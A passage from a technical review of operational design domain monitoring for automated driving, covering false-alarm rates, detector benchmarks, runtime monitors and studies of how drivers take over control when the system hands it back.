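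Careless terminology can keep an assessor from noticing that a network's training distribution differs from the car's operational design domain. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) defines a network's domain by its training data and uses "out-of-domain" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably. A manufacturer could submit test results for such a detector as evidence that its car recognises domain exits, although the detector never checks the written limits. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) separates the distribution of sensor data from the domain, which people describe in terms of weather, road features and traffic. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for a system architecture that passes an input to the learned component only if it falls within both the distribution and the domain.

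An out-of-distribution check is useful mainly because it can react to conditions that nobody named in the domain description. Smoke changes the camera image, so the check may raise an alarm even if the description doesn't mention smoke. Black ice may leave the image looking ordinary, and then neither this check nor one based on the description reacts.

An alarm from the check is weaker evidence than it seems, though. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains that researchers usually score these checks on how well they separate training-like data from other data, regardless of how the monitored network performs. A check with a high score may therefore stop the car for unfamiliar images that the network handles well, and accept familiar ones that the network gets wrong. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) adds that detecting unfamiliar data reveals little about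 how the system will behave.

The check for domain exit also needs its own domain. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their method partly because each would need its own training, assurance and domain description. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) proposes giving a network's uncertainty estimator a wider domain than the network itself. For example, if the network can handle 2.5 mm/h of rain, the estimator might have to work at 10 mm/h. The manufacturer then needs evidence that the estimator works in rain up to 10 mm/h, and has none for 20 mm/h.

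### Rare exits and false alarms

A safety argument must also cover false alarms, those raised while the vehicle is still inside its domain, because they can easily outnumber the genuine ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a truck leaves its domain once every 500 hours. Its monitor checks once a minute, detects every exit and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks made inside the domain. It would then raise about three false alarms for each genuine one.

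- checks per true exit = 500 × 60 = 30,000
- false exits per true exit = 30,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3

Only one alarm in four is genuine, although the monitor is correct in 99.99% of the checks inside the domain. In a region where the weather takes the truck out of its domain every 50 hours, about 77% of the same monitor's alarms would be genuine. The manufacturer therefore can't work out how often an alarm on the road will be right from test-track detection and false-alarm rates alone, because it also needs to know how often exits occur.

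To bring the first truck down to one false exit for every ten true ones, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 300,000 checks. Requiring two alarms in a row instead would meet that target if false alarms were independent, leaving fewer than one false exit for every 3,000 true ones. But the cause of a false alarm, such as spray from a lorry ahead, often lasts longer than a minute. If half the false alarms are still there at the next check, the ratio of false exits to true ones falls only from 3 to about 1.5. The truck would also detect genuine exits a minute later, after travelling another 1.3 km at 80 km/h.

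A driverless truck makes a needless stop each time it falsely detects a domain exit. The safety argument then has to show that responding to one true exit prevents more harm than three unnecessary stops cause. This is plausible if the true exits are into heavy snow and the truck stops in lay-bys, but much less plausible if it tends to stop in a live lane.

Because exits are rare, it also takes a long time to prove a low miss rate. To support the claim that a monitor misses fewer than one exit in 100, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need 299 exits in a row without a miss (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). At one exit in 500 hours, this takes about 150,000 hours of driving, or 150 days for a fleet of 100 trucks that each drive ten hours a day. The calculation assumes that the exits are independent and typical of later ones, that something other than the monitor records each exit, and that the monitor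 doesn't change during that time. Staged exits on a test track are quicker, but they include only conditions that the testers thought of and could produce.

### Conditions nobody listed

Loba and colleagues call domain exits "inevitable" because trucks operate in an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Wiesbrock considers it impossible to list every conceivable driving situation. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers can analyse only the features of the outside environment they can imagine, and that perfect recognition of the boundary is impossible.

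The same concern underlies the work of the safety engineer Philip Koopman and UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. A domain description lists a finite number of attributes, but roads keep producing conditions that are not on the list. Some will be dangerous, and a domain monitor cannot test for them, so no argument made before deployment can show that a vehicle will notice everything it cannot handle. Loba and colleagues cite UL 4600 for the use of safety performance indicators, which let a manufacturer keep testing its claims once vehicles are on the road.

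This conclusion is sound, but it does not establish how often dangerous unlisted conditions occur. The usual reply is that a manufacturer needs to show only that the remaining risk is reasonable. It can start with a conservative domain, watch what happens on the road and correct the description. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but is held to a simpler limit of 12 km/h. Loba and colleagues use field evidence to learn what developers could not know beforehand, and would narrow the domain if a sensor proves too weak.

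A safety margin like the drone's allows for errors in measuring wind, but it doesn't protect against a condition missing from the domain's description. Excluding whole types of road or weather is more useful against missing conditions, because the vehicle then encounters fewer surprises of every kind.

Field feedback works only if someone recognises the problem. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the written limit of Mach 0.4, so engineers would soon discover the mistake and could raise the limit to 0.5. Such a mistake is easy to find because the aircraft already measures its speed. Engineers cannot correct a missed exit that leaves no trace in a car's stored data.

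Even with good reporting, the value of feedback depends on how the unlisted conditions are distributed. In another invented example, dangerous unlisted conditions occur once in 1,000 hours of driving, and a fleet drives 1,000 hours a day. The engineers add each condition to the description after it first appears.

- If there are ten such conditions, all equally common, the fleet meets each one about every ten days. Engineers would very probably have dealt with all ten within three months.
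- If there are 1,000 such conditions, all equally rare, the fleet meets each one about every three years. After a year, the engineers would have dealt with about 31% of them, and the fleet would still meet an unlisted one roughly every day and a half.

The conservative approach works well in the first case. In the second, a year without a crash would be weak evidence about the next year, because the vehicles would not yet have met most of the dangerous conditions. A larger fleet would meet them sooner, but would also meet more of them each day. A manufacturer could find out which case it is in by recording how often its vehicles meet a new kind of problem and whether that rate is falling. A falling rate would support a claim that the risk is reasonable, but not a claim that the monitor recognises every exit.

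### Aviation, rail and AI agents

Aircraft have long had a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed, which is similar to an operational design domain. Kaakai and colleagues, who helped draft an aviation standard for machine learning, extend the idea to learned functions. Their domain covers the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of its systems, so it can be used to specify whether a function must still work after a sensor fails. They also list options for monitoring and fallback. Because an aircraft cannot pull over, the fallback is often to pass the task to conventional software or to replace an implausible value. In 2023, aviation standards still lacked a defined process for developing such a domain and checking that the data covered it.

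In rail, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on a German specification from 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, whose definition of a domain closely follows SAE's. In its example, experts set limits on brightness, rotation (at most 30° either way) and displacement (up to 5 mm) in photographs of a workpiece. A computer can measure all three in the image, which is far easier than measuring rain from a moving truck. The paper concentrates on describing the domain and detecting when its limits are exceeded, and compares this detection to spotting data that have drifted away from the training data. Fallback would need more work, because a moving train needs a plan for stopping, whereas an inspection camera can take another photograph.

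Some researchers have proposed operational design domains for general AI systems. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the risks of a general-purpose model are intractable to assess without a defined range of use, because it has too many possible applications. She proposes a taxonomy for describing that range, which developers and auditors can use to identify hazards. A working system would also need a monitor and a fallback. For example, a chatbot whose domain excluded medical advice would have to recognise a medical question in ordinary conversation.

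*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses the domain mainly as a basis for tests. Since nobody can list all the situations a military AI agent might meet, the paper suggests declaring a bounded mission and sampling systematically from it. Testers then claim coverage of the declared mission, so they could reach full coverage and still miss situations the declaration omits. Like Khlaaf's proposal, the paper emphasizes describing the domain, and a fielded system would need its own way to detect that the mission had changed.

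*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built on language models, includes all three parts. The domain covers permission as well as physical ability, so a hospital may bar a robot from a crowded corridor at certain hours even if it could get through. The system estimates the probability that it is outside its domain and uses this to choose safety margins, then makes a definite choice between continuing normally, restricting its operation and going to a minimal risk condition. In the paper's example, a robot may use a dimly lit corridor as long as it stays below a set speed. Light, location and speed are easy to measure, so the example does little to solve the description problem for agents that work only with text or software.

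## How well monitors detect domain exit in tests

A safety argument must include an estimate of how often a monitor misses an exit. Developers can get one by running the monitor on recorded or simulated scenes where they already know whether the conditions are inside the domain. They should measure both the detection rate, or recall, which is the share of conditions outside the domain that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of conditions inside the domain that it flags by mistake. Neither rate is enough alone, as the example of the truck that pulls over in any snow showed.

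Both numbers depend on what the testers counted as outside the domain. Some count a named condition such as fog, some count any image that the car's object detector gets wrong, and others count objects that a network never saw in training. Only tests on named conditions directly measure how well a monitor detects domain exit.

### Naming the condition in a picture

The most direct kind of test is to show a model a picture and check whether it names the right condition. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models this way, without training them for the task. These models accept pictures and text and answer in text. The test used 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions. Many of the conditions came from ISO 34503, including road markings, signs, surface damage and 12 kinds of weather. The prompts listed the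 conditions, so the test did not cover unforeseen ones.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right condition in 73% of the pictures, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 72%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 67% and the smaller Molmo in 45%. On the 120 weather pictures, Llama scored 77%, GPT-4o 72% and Gemini 69%, but these scores are too close to rank the three models on so few pictures.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice among the best models. GPT-4o had a recall of 40% when the prompt simply listed the conditions. Splitting the list among five specialised prompts, each telling the model to reason step by step, raised recall to 73%. A prompt that made the model recheck its answers lowered it to 36%. The team chose the best prompt using the same pictures it later used to compare the models, so the top scores are probably slightly too high.

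The test also did not measure false alarms, because each picture has one correct label and the team did not count extra labels as errors. The weather prompt allowed two answers when the model was unsure. Most of the photographs show their condition clearly and in daylight, whereas a car approaching the limit of its domain has to judge drizzle that is turning into rain. Ünal and colleagues conclude that 73% is too low for a monitor in the car, and suggest using the models offline, for example to check a route before a service starts. Newer models may score higher, but this test would still not measure their false alarms.

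Rain appears to be harder to recognise than snow. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a small vision-language model classified every snowy scene correctly and more than 90% of the clear ones. It did worse on rain and labelled some rainy scenes as clear when the visual signs were weak. A monitor that made these errors in a car limited to dry roads would miss the domain exit.

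The evidence is even thinner for the road surface. Subramanian and Büker, in *ODD monitoring in Autonomous Vehicles*, report a lack of algorithms that estimate friction directly from camera images. Most systems sort images into classes such as dry, wet or snowy. The few available datasets have far more images of some classes than others, and researchers lack good ways to check whether results carry over to other roads. The mix of images distorts the measured accuracy, as with Wiesbrock's cats and dogs. On a test set with 95% dry asphalt and 5% ice, a program that always outputs "dry" is 95% accurate but never detects ice.

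Older results were also weak in the dark. *Fuzzy-Logic and Deep Learning for Environmental Condition-Aware Road Surface Classification* (2025) cites work from 2016 that classified roads at night with only about 70% accuracy. It also cites an attempt to add sound recordings to video, but classification still got worse in bad weather.

### Predicting when perception will fail

Another kind of monitor tries to predict whether the car's object detector is about to miss something. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests such monitors on BDD100k, a public collection of driving images. The monitors used each image's weather, scene type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur to predict whether a widely used object detector would miss an object in it. The researchers trained the monitors on 6,127 images and tested them on 2,626 others, 87% of which fell inside a domain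 derived from the training images.

The researchers compared their monitor, which uses fuzzy rules, with standard classifiers and a program that answered at random. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Monitor | Images with a missed object that it flagged | Other images that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 51% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 40% |
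| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 2% |

None of the monitors clearly beats guessing. In the published scores, caught and uncaught errors should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47% of the images, so small differences in score mean little. The researchers attribute their own monitor's small benefit to the detector's reliability inside the domain, but by their figures the detector still missed at least one object in about four in ten images there.

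They then counted only dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms but caught none of these errors. The neural network caught about 85% of them but needlessly rejected 77% of all images. The test set contained only about a dozen such errors, too few to show which design is better. The monitors also took the weather and time of day from the dataset's labels. In a car, this information would have to come from a classifier, which would sometimes be wrong.

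Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine a neural network detector's uncertainty with the attributes of the written domain. Their example is a self-parking car. They trace how rain, fog, poor light or speed could lead to a hazard, such as hitting a hidden pedestrian. They turn this analysis into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability table at each point. They measure the detector's uncertainty by running it several times with random parts switched off and seeing how much its answers vary. While the car is driving, the Bayesian network takes in the current conditions and returns a confidence score for the detector.

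Scoring confidence this way could be better than treating every permitted condition alike, since a detector may be less reliable in moderate rain than in sunshine even if the domain allows both. But once the system detects rain, the calculation treats "rainy" as an established fact. If a classifier labeled a rainy scene as clear, the calculation would treat that label as fact too, and the confidence score would rise when it should fall.

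In a proof of concept, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance let a program learn the limits of the domain from simulated drives. Some of the published rules show why such systems need testing. With the other conditions in range, they put a car travelling at 50 km/h outside its domain. At 60 km/h in modest rain, the car satisfies both a rule that puts it outside and one that puts it inside. If "fog" means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, another pair of rules allows driving fast in heavy rain when visibility is poor and forbids it when visibility is good. The program has probably fitted quirks of the simulated drives. An engineer can spot such mistakes because the rules are readable, which is an advantage over a neural network.

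### Strange objects on the road

Researchers have made much faster progress with anomaly detectors, which mark the pixels of a camera image that don't look like anything in the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes five common benchmarks. The anomalies are objects such as animals and unusual vehicles in three of them, and small obstacles such as boxes and debris in the other two.

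The usual score is the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Testers set the detector to mark 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it also marks. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, whose organisers keep the correct answers secret, a method from 2022 marked 40.8% of ordinary pixels. The detector in *LARAD* (2026) marked 2.5%, and a competing method marked slightly fewer. *LARAD* does worse on small, isolated obstacles because it relies on the layout of the scene to decide what is out of place.

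Another benchmark, RoadAnomaly, has only 60 images. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks detectors on it, and the best one wrongly flags 2.1% of ordinary pixels. Two detectors that need no additional training flag 9.8% and 61.6%, so the effect of skipping that training depends heavily on the method.

The scores also depend on which part of the picture counts. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on the 1,203 frames of LostAndFound, a benchmark of small obstacles on the road. Under the standard practice of ignoring everything outside the road area, the detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of ordinary pixels. Scoring the whole picture raised the figure to 70.5%, because sky, buildings and trees then counted. A car could also check only the road, but it would have to find the road's edges itself, whereas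 the benchmark supplies them.

Even a false-positive rate of 1.8% is hard to translate into a number of false alarms. A frame in LostAndFound has about two million pixels. If the road fills a quarter of it, the detector wrongly marks some 9,500 ordinary pixels per frame on average. These might form one patch the size of a box or scattered specks that later software discards, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. De Martino and colleagues also made the method fast enough for a car, at 75 frames per second on a small computer. That speed is for images reduced to 640 pixels wide, whereas the LostAndFound accuracy comes from images 2,048 pixels wide.

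The designers know in advance what sort of anomaly to expect. Some train their detectors by pasting cut-out objects into ordinary street scenes, and the collection that supplies the cut-outs includes cows and horses, so an animal on the road may resemble something in the training data. The detector tested by de Martino and colleagues was trained only on ordinary scenes, so its good result on the road area is stronger evidence that it can detect objects nobody foresaw. But none of the five benchmarks tests whether a detector can detect fog, ice or heavy rain. These detectors may help with a description gap, such as a mattress on a permitted motorway, but their scores don't show how often they would miss a breach of a weather limit.

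### Three monitors on a landing approach

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests several kinds of monitor in combination on the task of finding the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. The written domain limits the aircraft's position and attitude, for example to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 10° of roll. It also requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The researchers trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images from inside this domain, then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of other runways. Without monitors, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images.

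They placed three monitors in series:

- The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor checks whether the detector's internal values resemble those it produced when it was right.

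The table's figures are percentages of the whole test set, except in the last column, which can be calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
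| Domain and model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, which the researchers take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But they rejected 41% of all images to do so, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The result for an image that passes all three monitors is therefore only slightly more likely to be correct than the result for an unchecked image. The researchers consider the share of correct results rejected too high for safety-critical systems.

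The domain monitor's row has to be read differently from the other two. This monitor received the position and attitude recorded with each image, so it made no measurement errors, and every image it rejected was outside the permitted ranges. The 15.9% are therefore images from outside the domain that the detector handled correctly, not false exits. The detector erred on about 22% of the images outside the ranges and 20% of those inside, so in this test the written boundary did little to separate the images the detector could handle from those it couldn't. A regulator might still want the boundary enforced, because nobody has produced evidence to support flying beyond it. The test did not measure how accurately an aircraft would determine its own position.

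### Fog and blur that the monitors had not seen

In a second experiment, the researchers added artificial fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to the same images, each at three strengths. The written domain excludes fog, so a foggy image is a domain exit. The domain monitor couldn't detect it because the dataset doesn't record weather. Only the other two monitors could have detected it, and they had been trained only on images without these effects.

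| Images | Landing detector's error rate | Rejected by out-of-distribution monitor | Rejected by model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 13% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 14% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 17% |
| Light frosted blur | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 72% | 19% |

The out-of-distribution monitor detected domain exits caused by fog at rates of 40%, 79% and 95% as the fog thickened. It also rejected 19% of the unaltered images, some of which were outside the domain because of the aircraft's position. This is fairly good for a monitor whose designers gave it no examples of fog and used only four simple measurements. But the landing detector still worked on 71% of the images in heavy fog, so most of the rejections there were unnecessary for its task. They count as mistakes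 if the monitor is meant to predict errors, but not if it is meant to enforce the domain.

Medium-strength frosted blur, which looks like frost on a lens, nearly doubled the landing detector's error rate, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected no more images than it did without the blur. The same monitor rejected almost every image with even light random noise. Its sensitivity depends on whether a disturbance changes one of the four measurements, which has little to do with how much the disturbance harms the detector.

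The model-scope monitor was the most efficient on unaltered images but largely missed the new disturbances. With the strongest noise, the landing detector failed on 82% of the images, and this monitor caught only about 6% of those failures.

These disturbances also roughly test sensor health checks, since a faulty camera can cause blur and noise. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and vibrating sensor mounts alongside heavier rain and fog as causes of the same kind of shift, in which the form of the data changes. An alarm based on the image alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the car should clean its lens or leave the road.

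### Simulated weather and rare conditions

A simulation by Sun shows how much driving can deteriorate in conditions absent from training. Sun tested two driving programs that had been trained in a simulator at clear noon, clear sunset and wet noon. The tests used a different simulated town and 27 combinations of weather and light, including fog and night. In each combination, each program drove 100 times along a lane and 100 times through a junction.

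The better program estimates quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, then decides how to steer and brake. At noon under cloud, it completed every drive and met its safety requirements for staying in the lane and estimating that distance accurately. In heavy fog at night, it completed 65% of the junction drives and broke a requirement in 49% of them. The other program, which turns the image directly into driving commands, broke its lane-keeping requirement in 71% of the junction drives in the same conditions.

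Sun then used the results to define the domain. A condition was acceptable if violations stayed below 5% and, for the better program, if the average error in distance was also below 0.2 m. On the lane-following task, the better program's domain included light fog and light or medium rain, at noon and at sunset, but no night-time conditions. The other program failed the 5% limit in every condition, so its domain was empty.

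Counting only completed drives would have missed some of the danger. In medium fog at noon, the better program finished 97% of its junction drives but broke a requirement in 9%. Sun's categories are also hard to apply to real roads. "Light" fog, for example, means a simulator setting of up to 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, with no visibility given in metres.

Known conditions can also be unfamiliar to a model if they are rare in its training data. Ünal and colleagues ran their four models on Mapillary Vistas, an established collection of street images with common categories such as roads, buildings and standard signs. GPT-4o found 92% of the items, compared with 72% on the team's own finer list, and 82% of the items it reported on Mapillary were correct. Gemini found 98% of the Mapillary items, but only 71% of its reports were correct. The team warns that scores on common categories can overstate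 how ready a model is to monitor a domain.

### From a single image to a whole exit

Almost all the monitor scores above come from single images, but a car receives a stream of images and has to decide when to act. Suppose a monitor checks one image per second, recognises fog in 72% of foggy images and raises the alarm after three positive results in a row. If its errors were independent between images, it would take six seconds on average to raise the alarm, during which a car at 110 km/h would travel about 183 m. A monitor with 95% recall would take a little over three seconds.

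The same rule, requiring three alarms in a row, would suppress many false alarms, but not enough if the false alarm rate per image is high. At a rate of 19%, about that of the out-of-distribution monitor on unaltered images, three false alarms in a row would occur by chance roughly every three minutes.

Real errors tend to persist, like the false alarms caused by lorry spray. If a classifier mistakes a particular fog for haze, it will probably do so again a second later, and the alarm may never come. Developers need continuous recordings to test for this, because even a large collection of unrelated photographs can't show whether an error persists.

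None of these image tests measures warning time, because a photograph of fog doesn't show when the fog began. Sun's work comes closer to measuring it, because it also includes a monitor that compares lane markings with a map, and simulated drives in which the car enters regions marked as outside its domain. However, map regions have sharp edges, unlike rain that slowly gets heavier.

Other work tests the car's response separately from recognition. Yu and colleagues simulated the response and demonstrated each part of their monitor separately. Ferreira and Fallahi cite 2024 research in which the timing of the final manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stopped both affected safety after a fault. A late alarm changes which stopping places the car can still reach, so recognition and response need to be tested together.

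Such a test could take place in a fog chamber or on a track with a visibility meter beside the road. The testers would record when visibility fell below the written limit, when the monitor reacted, when the car issued its transition demand, and when and where it stopped. They would repeat the test with fog that thickens at different speeds, and include runs in which visibility approaches the limit without crossing it. At 110 km/h, the six-second delay in the example would add about 183 m to the 422 m that the car needs for Regulation 157's ten seconds and normal braking. If the driver did not respond, the car would stop about 605 m after the fog had put it outside its domain.

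## How drivers respond when the system hands back control

Once a Level 3 car has detected a domain exit, safety depends on the driver taking over, or on the car's ability to stop if the driver does nothing. Researchers have studied these handovers mostly in driving simulators. A volunteer reads or plays a game while the simulated car drives, then receives a transition demand and takes the wheel.

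Researchers choose the warning time, the interval between the demand to take over and the moment the car would reach the obstacle or boundary. They then measure the takeover time, which usually runs from the demand to the driver's first deliberate action. They commonly count an action as deliberate if the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

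### Less than three seconds on average

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The 520 mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s and averaged 2.72 s. The table shows how much mean takeover time changed when researchers varied one condition within an experiment.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
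|---|---|
| Alert by sound or vibration, not just a visual signal | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Driver can anticipate the demand | −0.54 s |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Eyes closed before the demand | +1.19 s |
| Task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Longer warning time | +1.35 s |

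The figures for alerts, anticipation, traffic and closed eyes each come from only a few studies. The effect of traffic is particularly uncertain, because *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that heavier traffic shortened takeover times.

Drivers who get a longer warning take longer to resume control because they have no reason to hurry, and they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. A short takeover time can therefore indicate a poor takeover. Several studies found that drivers with little warning reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018), an analysis of 753 simulated takeovers, found that warning time, traffic density and practice strongly affected performance, while the driver's age and secondary task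 mattered much less.

Published mean takeover times also exclude participants who never reacted, since there is no takeover time to record for them, yet these are the drivers who matter most for safety.

### Exits the driver can expect

The system can predict the end of the driver's motorway route minutes in advance. Takeover times in such calm conditions vary widely. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which they ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 s. In the slowest experiment that Zhang and colleagues included, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 s on average.

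The drivers were using time they had been given, so these figures do not necessarily mean that ten seconds is too short for most people. At a planned exit at 130 km/h, the driver also has about nine more seconds during the automatic stop that follows.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 papers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that takeovers improve when drivers get more time than they need, but get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early demand as a false alarm and ignore it. In one of the reviewed studies, however, older drivers preferred a warning of 45 s to one of 15 s. For planned exits, a car could satisfy both groups with an early notice that requires no action, followed by the actual demand.

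### Exits that come without notice

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested drivers with a hidden obstacle. Participants read a scrolling text for about six minutes while the simulated car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, while two faster cars approached in the left lane. Of the 113 drivers analysed, 50 collided with another vehicle, mostly the first of the two faster cars.

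Slow reactions probably don't explain most of these crashes. A car travels 244 m in eight seconds at 110 km/h, so a driver who started braking at 4 m/s² within four seconds would have stopped before the obstacle. Many drivers instead moved into the left lane without enough room. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and changed lanes only after both fast cars had passed. The drivers who crashed also remembered less about the vehicles around them.

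The 44% collision rate is evidence that drivers who have just been reading can take control quickly and still make a poor decision. It is not an estimate of crash rates on the road, because a real Level 3 system should brake for a stationary vehicle by itself if the driver does nothing.

Fog doesn't seem to slow drivers' first reaction to a takeover demand. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* tested 30 drivers in 18 simulated scenarios with different visibility distances. They reacted after 3.12 s on average, and visibility made no significant difference. But a car at 110 km/h covers 95 m in that time, so in the earlier example of the motorway car in fog with 80 m visibility, an average driver would pass everything that was visible when the demand came before reacting to it.

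The demand can also come too late for any driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations where their lane keeping failed and they drifted out of the lane. One issued its demand 0.56 s before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 s. Both times are shorter than the shortest mean takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, 0.69 s, so a driver relying on the demand could not have acted as the fallback in either car.

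### Is ten seconds enough?

The best evidence for the ten-second rule comes from public roads. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues report that all their participants switched the automation off within ten seconds of the demand to take over. The timing and order of their actions varied, and depended more on where they were looking when the demand came than on practice.

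Simulator results also support ten seconds for a typical driver. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers at 100 km/h had a ten-second warning and took 1.4 to 6.7 s to take over. Across the experiments in the review that reported enough detail, researchers recommended an average warning of about 8.7 s, which is 6 s longer than the takeover time of 2.65 s. But the recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 s and depended partly on which warning times the researchers had tried.

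*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) compared take-over requests issued 18 s and 9 s before a conflict with a vehicle that came into view when the one ahead changed lanes. Drivers responded more safely to the earlier request. Ten seconds may therefore be enough for most people to take control but not to drive as well as they could.

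The slowest drivers may need much longer than average to take over. In another experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took over after 4.33 s on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1.2% of these drivers would need more than ten seconds for their first action. This estimate depends on the assumed distribution and excludes drivers who never respond.

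Most experiments treat the warning time as the time until the car reaches a hazard, whereas the ten seconds in Regulation 157 are normally the minimum time after the warning before the car starts to stop itself. A three-second response may therefore be too late in sudden fog, and a driver who takes 12 seconds may be fine if the car has kept driving safely.

Drivers can also use the ten seconds badly. In Schnebelen and colleagues' simulator, pressing a pedal or turning the wheel returned control to the driver. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds gives up the automation's help before working out what is happening, when she could have spent several more seconds looking around. It might help to train drivers to look around before acting, which would increase the average takeover time.

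Liang and colleagues want each car to adapt the length of its warning by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a margin. A car could use its cameras to see whether the driver is looking at the road or holding a phone. Predicting how well a particular person will cope is harder. Schnebelen and colleagues' best model, based on cognitive tests and annual mileage, was right about whether a driver would collide in 71% of cases, while always predicting no collision would have been right in 56%. When a car leaves its domain suddenly, it also can't lengthen the warning unless it detects the problem earlier.

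*Willingness to take responsibility* notes that Mercedes-Benz gave drivers ten seconds to take over, in line with the UN rule, and considers whether a driver could be liable for a crash during that time.

### When nobody takes over

Experiments provide little evidence about the share of drivers who fail to respond. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five of their 118 participants because of technical problems, loss of control, swerving onto the emergency lane or no response to the demand. At most 4% therefore failed to respond, and probably fewer. Even if all 30 participants in a small experiment respond, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level.

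Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied sleeping drivers, who are especially likely not to respond. They asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then let them nap in a simulator for 20, 40 or 60 minutes with the seat reclined. The demand to take over came with a voice message and a warning tone that sounded every five seconds and became continuous after 25 seconds. After 30 seconds, the simulated car came to a stop.

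Drivers woken from the deeper stages of sleep made more driving errors after taking over than drivers who were awake. Those woken from the lightest stage took clearly longer to take over. In drivers woken from deeper sleep, heart rate rose while brain activity still resembled sleep, which Tomzig and colleagues suspect reflects stress. They recommend either not waking drivers from deeper sleep or giving them enough time to recover before they drive.

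The automatic stop protects a driver who doesn't wake up, but not one who wakes after 20 seconds, presses the button and then drives badly, because the car treats the button press as a successful handover. A car could reduce this risk by requiring some sign that the driver is alert, for example several seconds of looking at the road, before handing over control.

The simulated car stopped on a straight rural road with no other traffic, so the experiment did not test whether the stop was safe. On a busy motorway, safety would depend on whether the car could reach the hard shoulder and whether the drivers behind noticed it slowing down.

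### The Level 3 cars on sale

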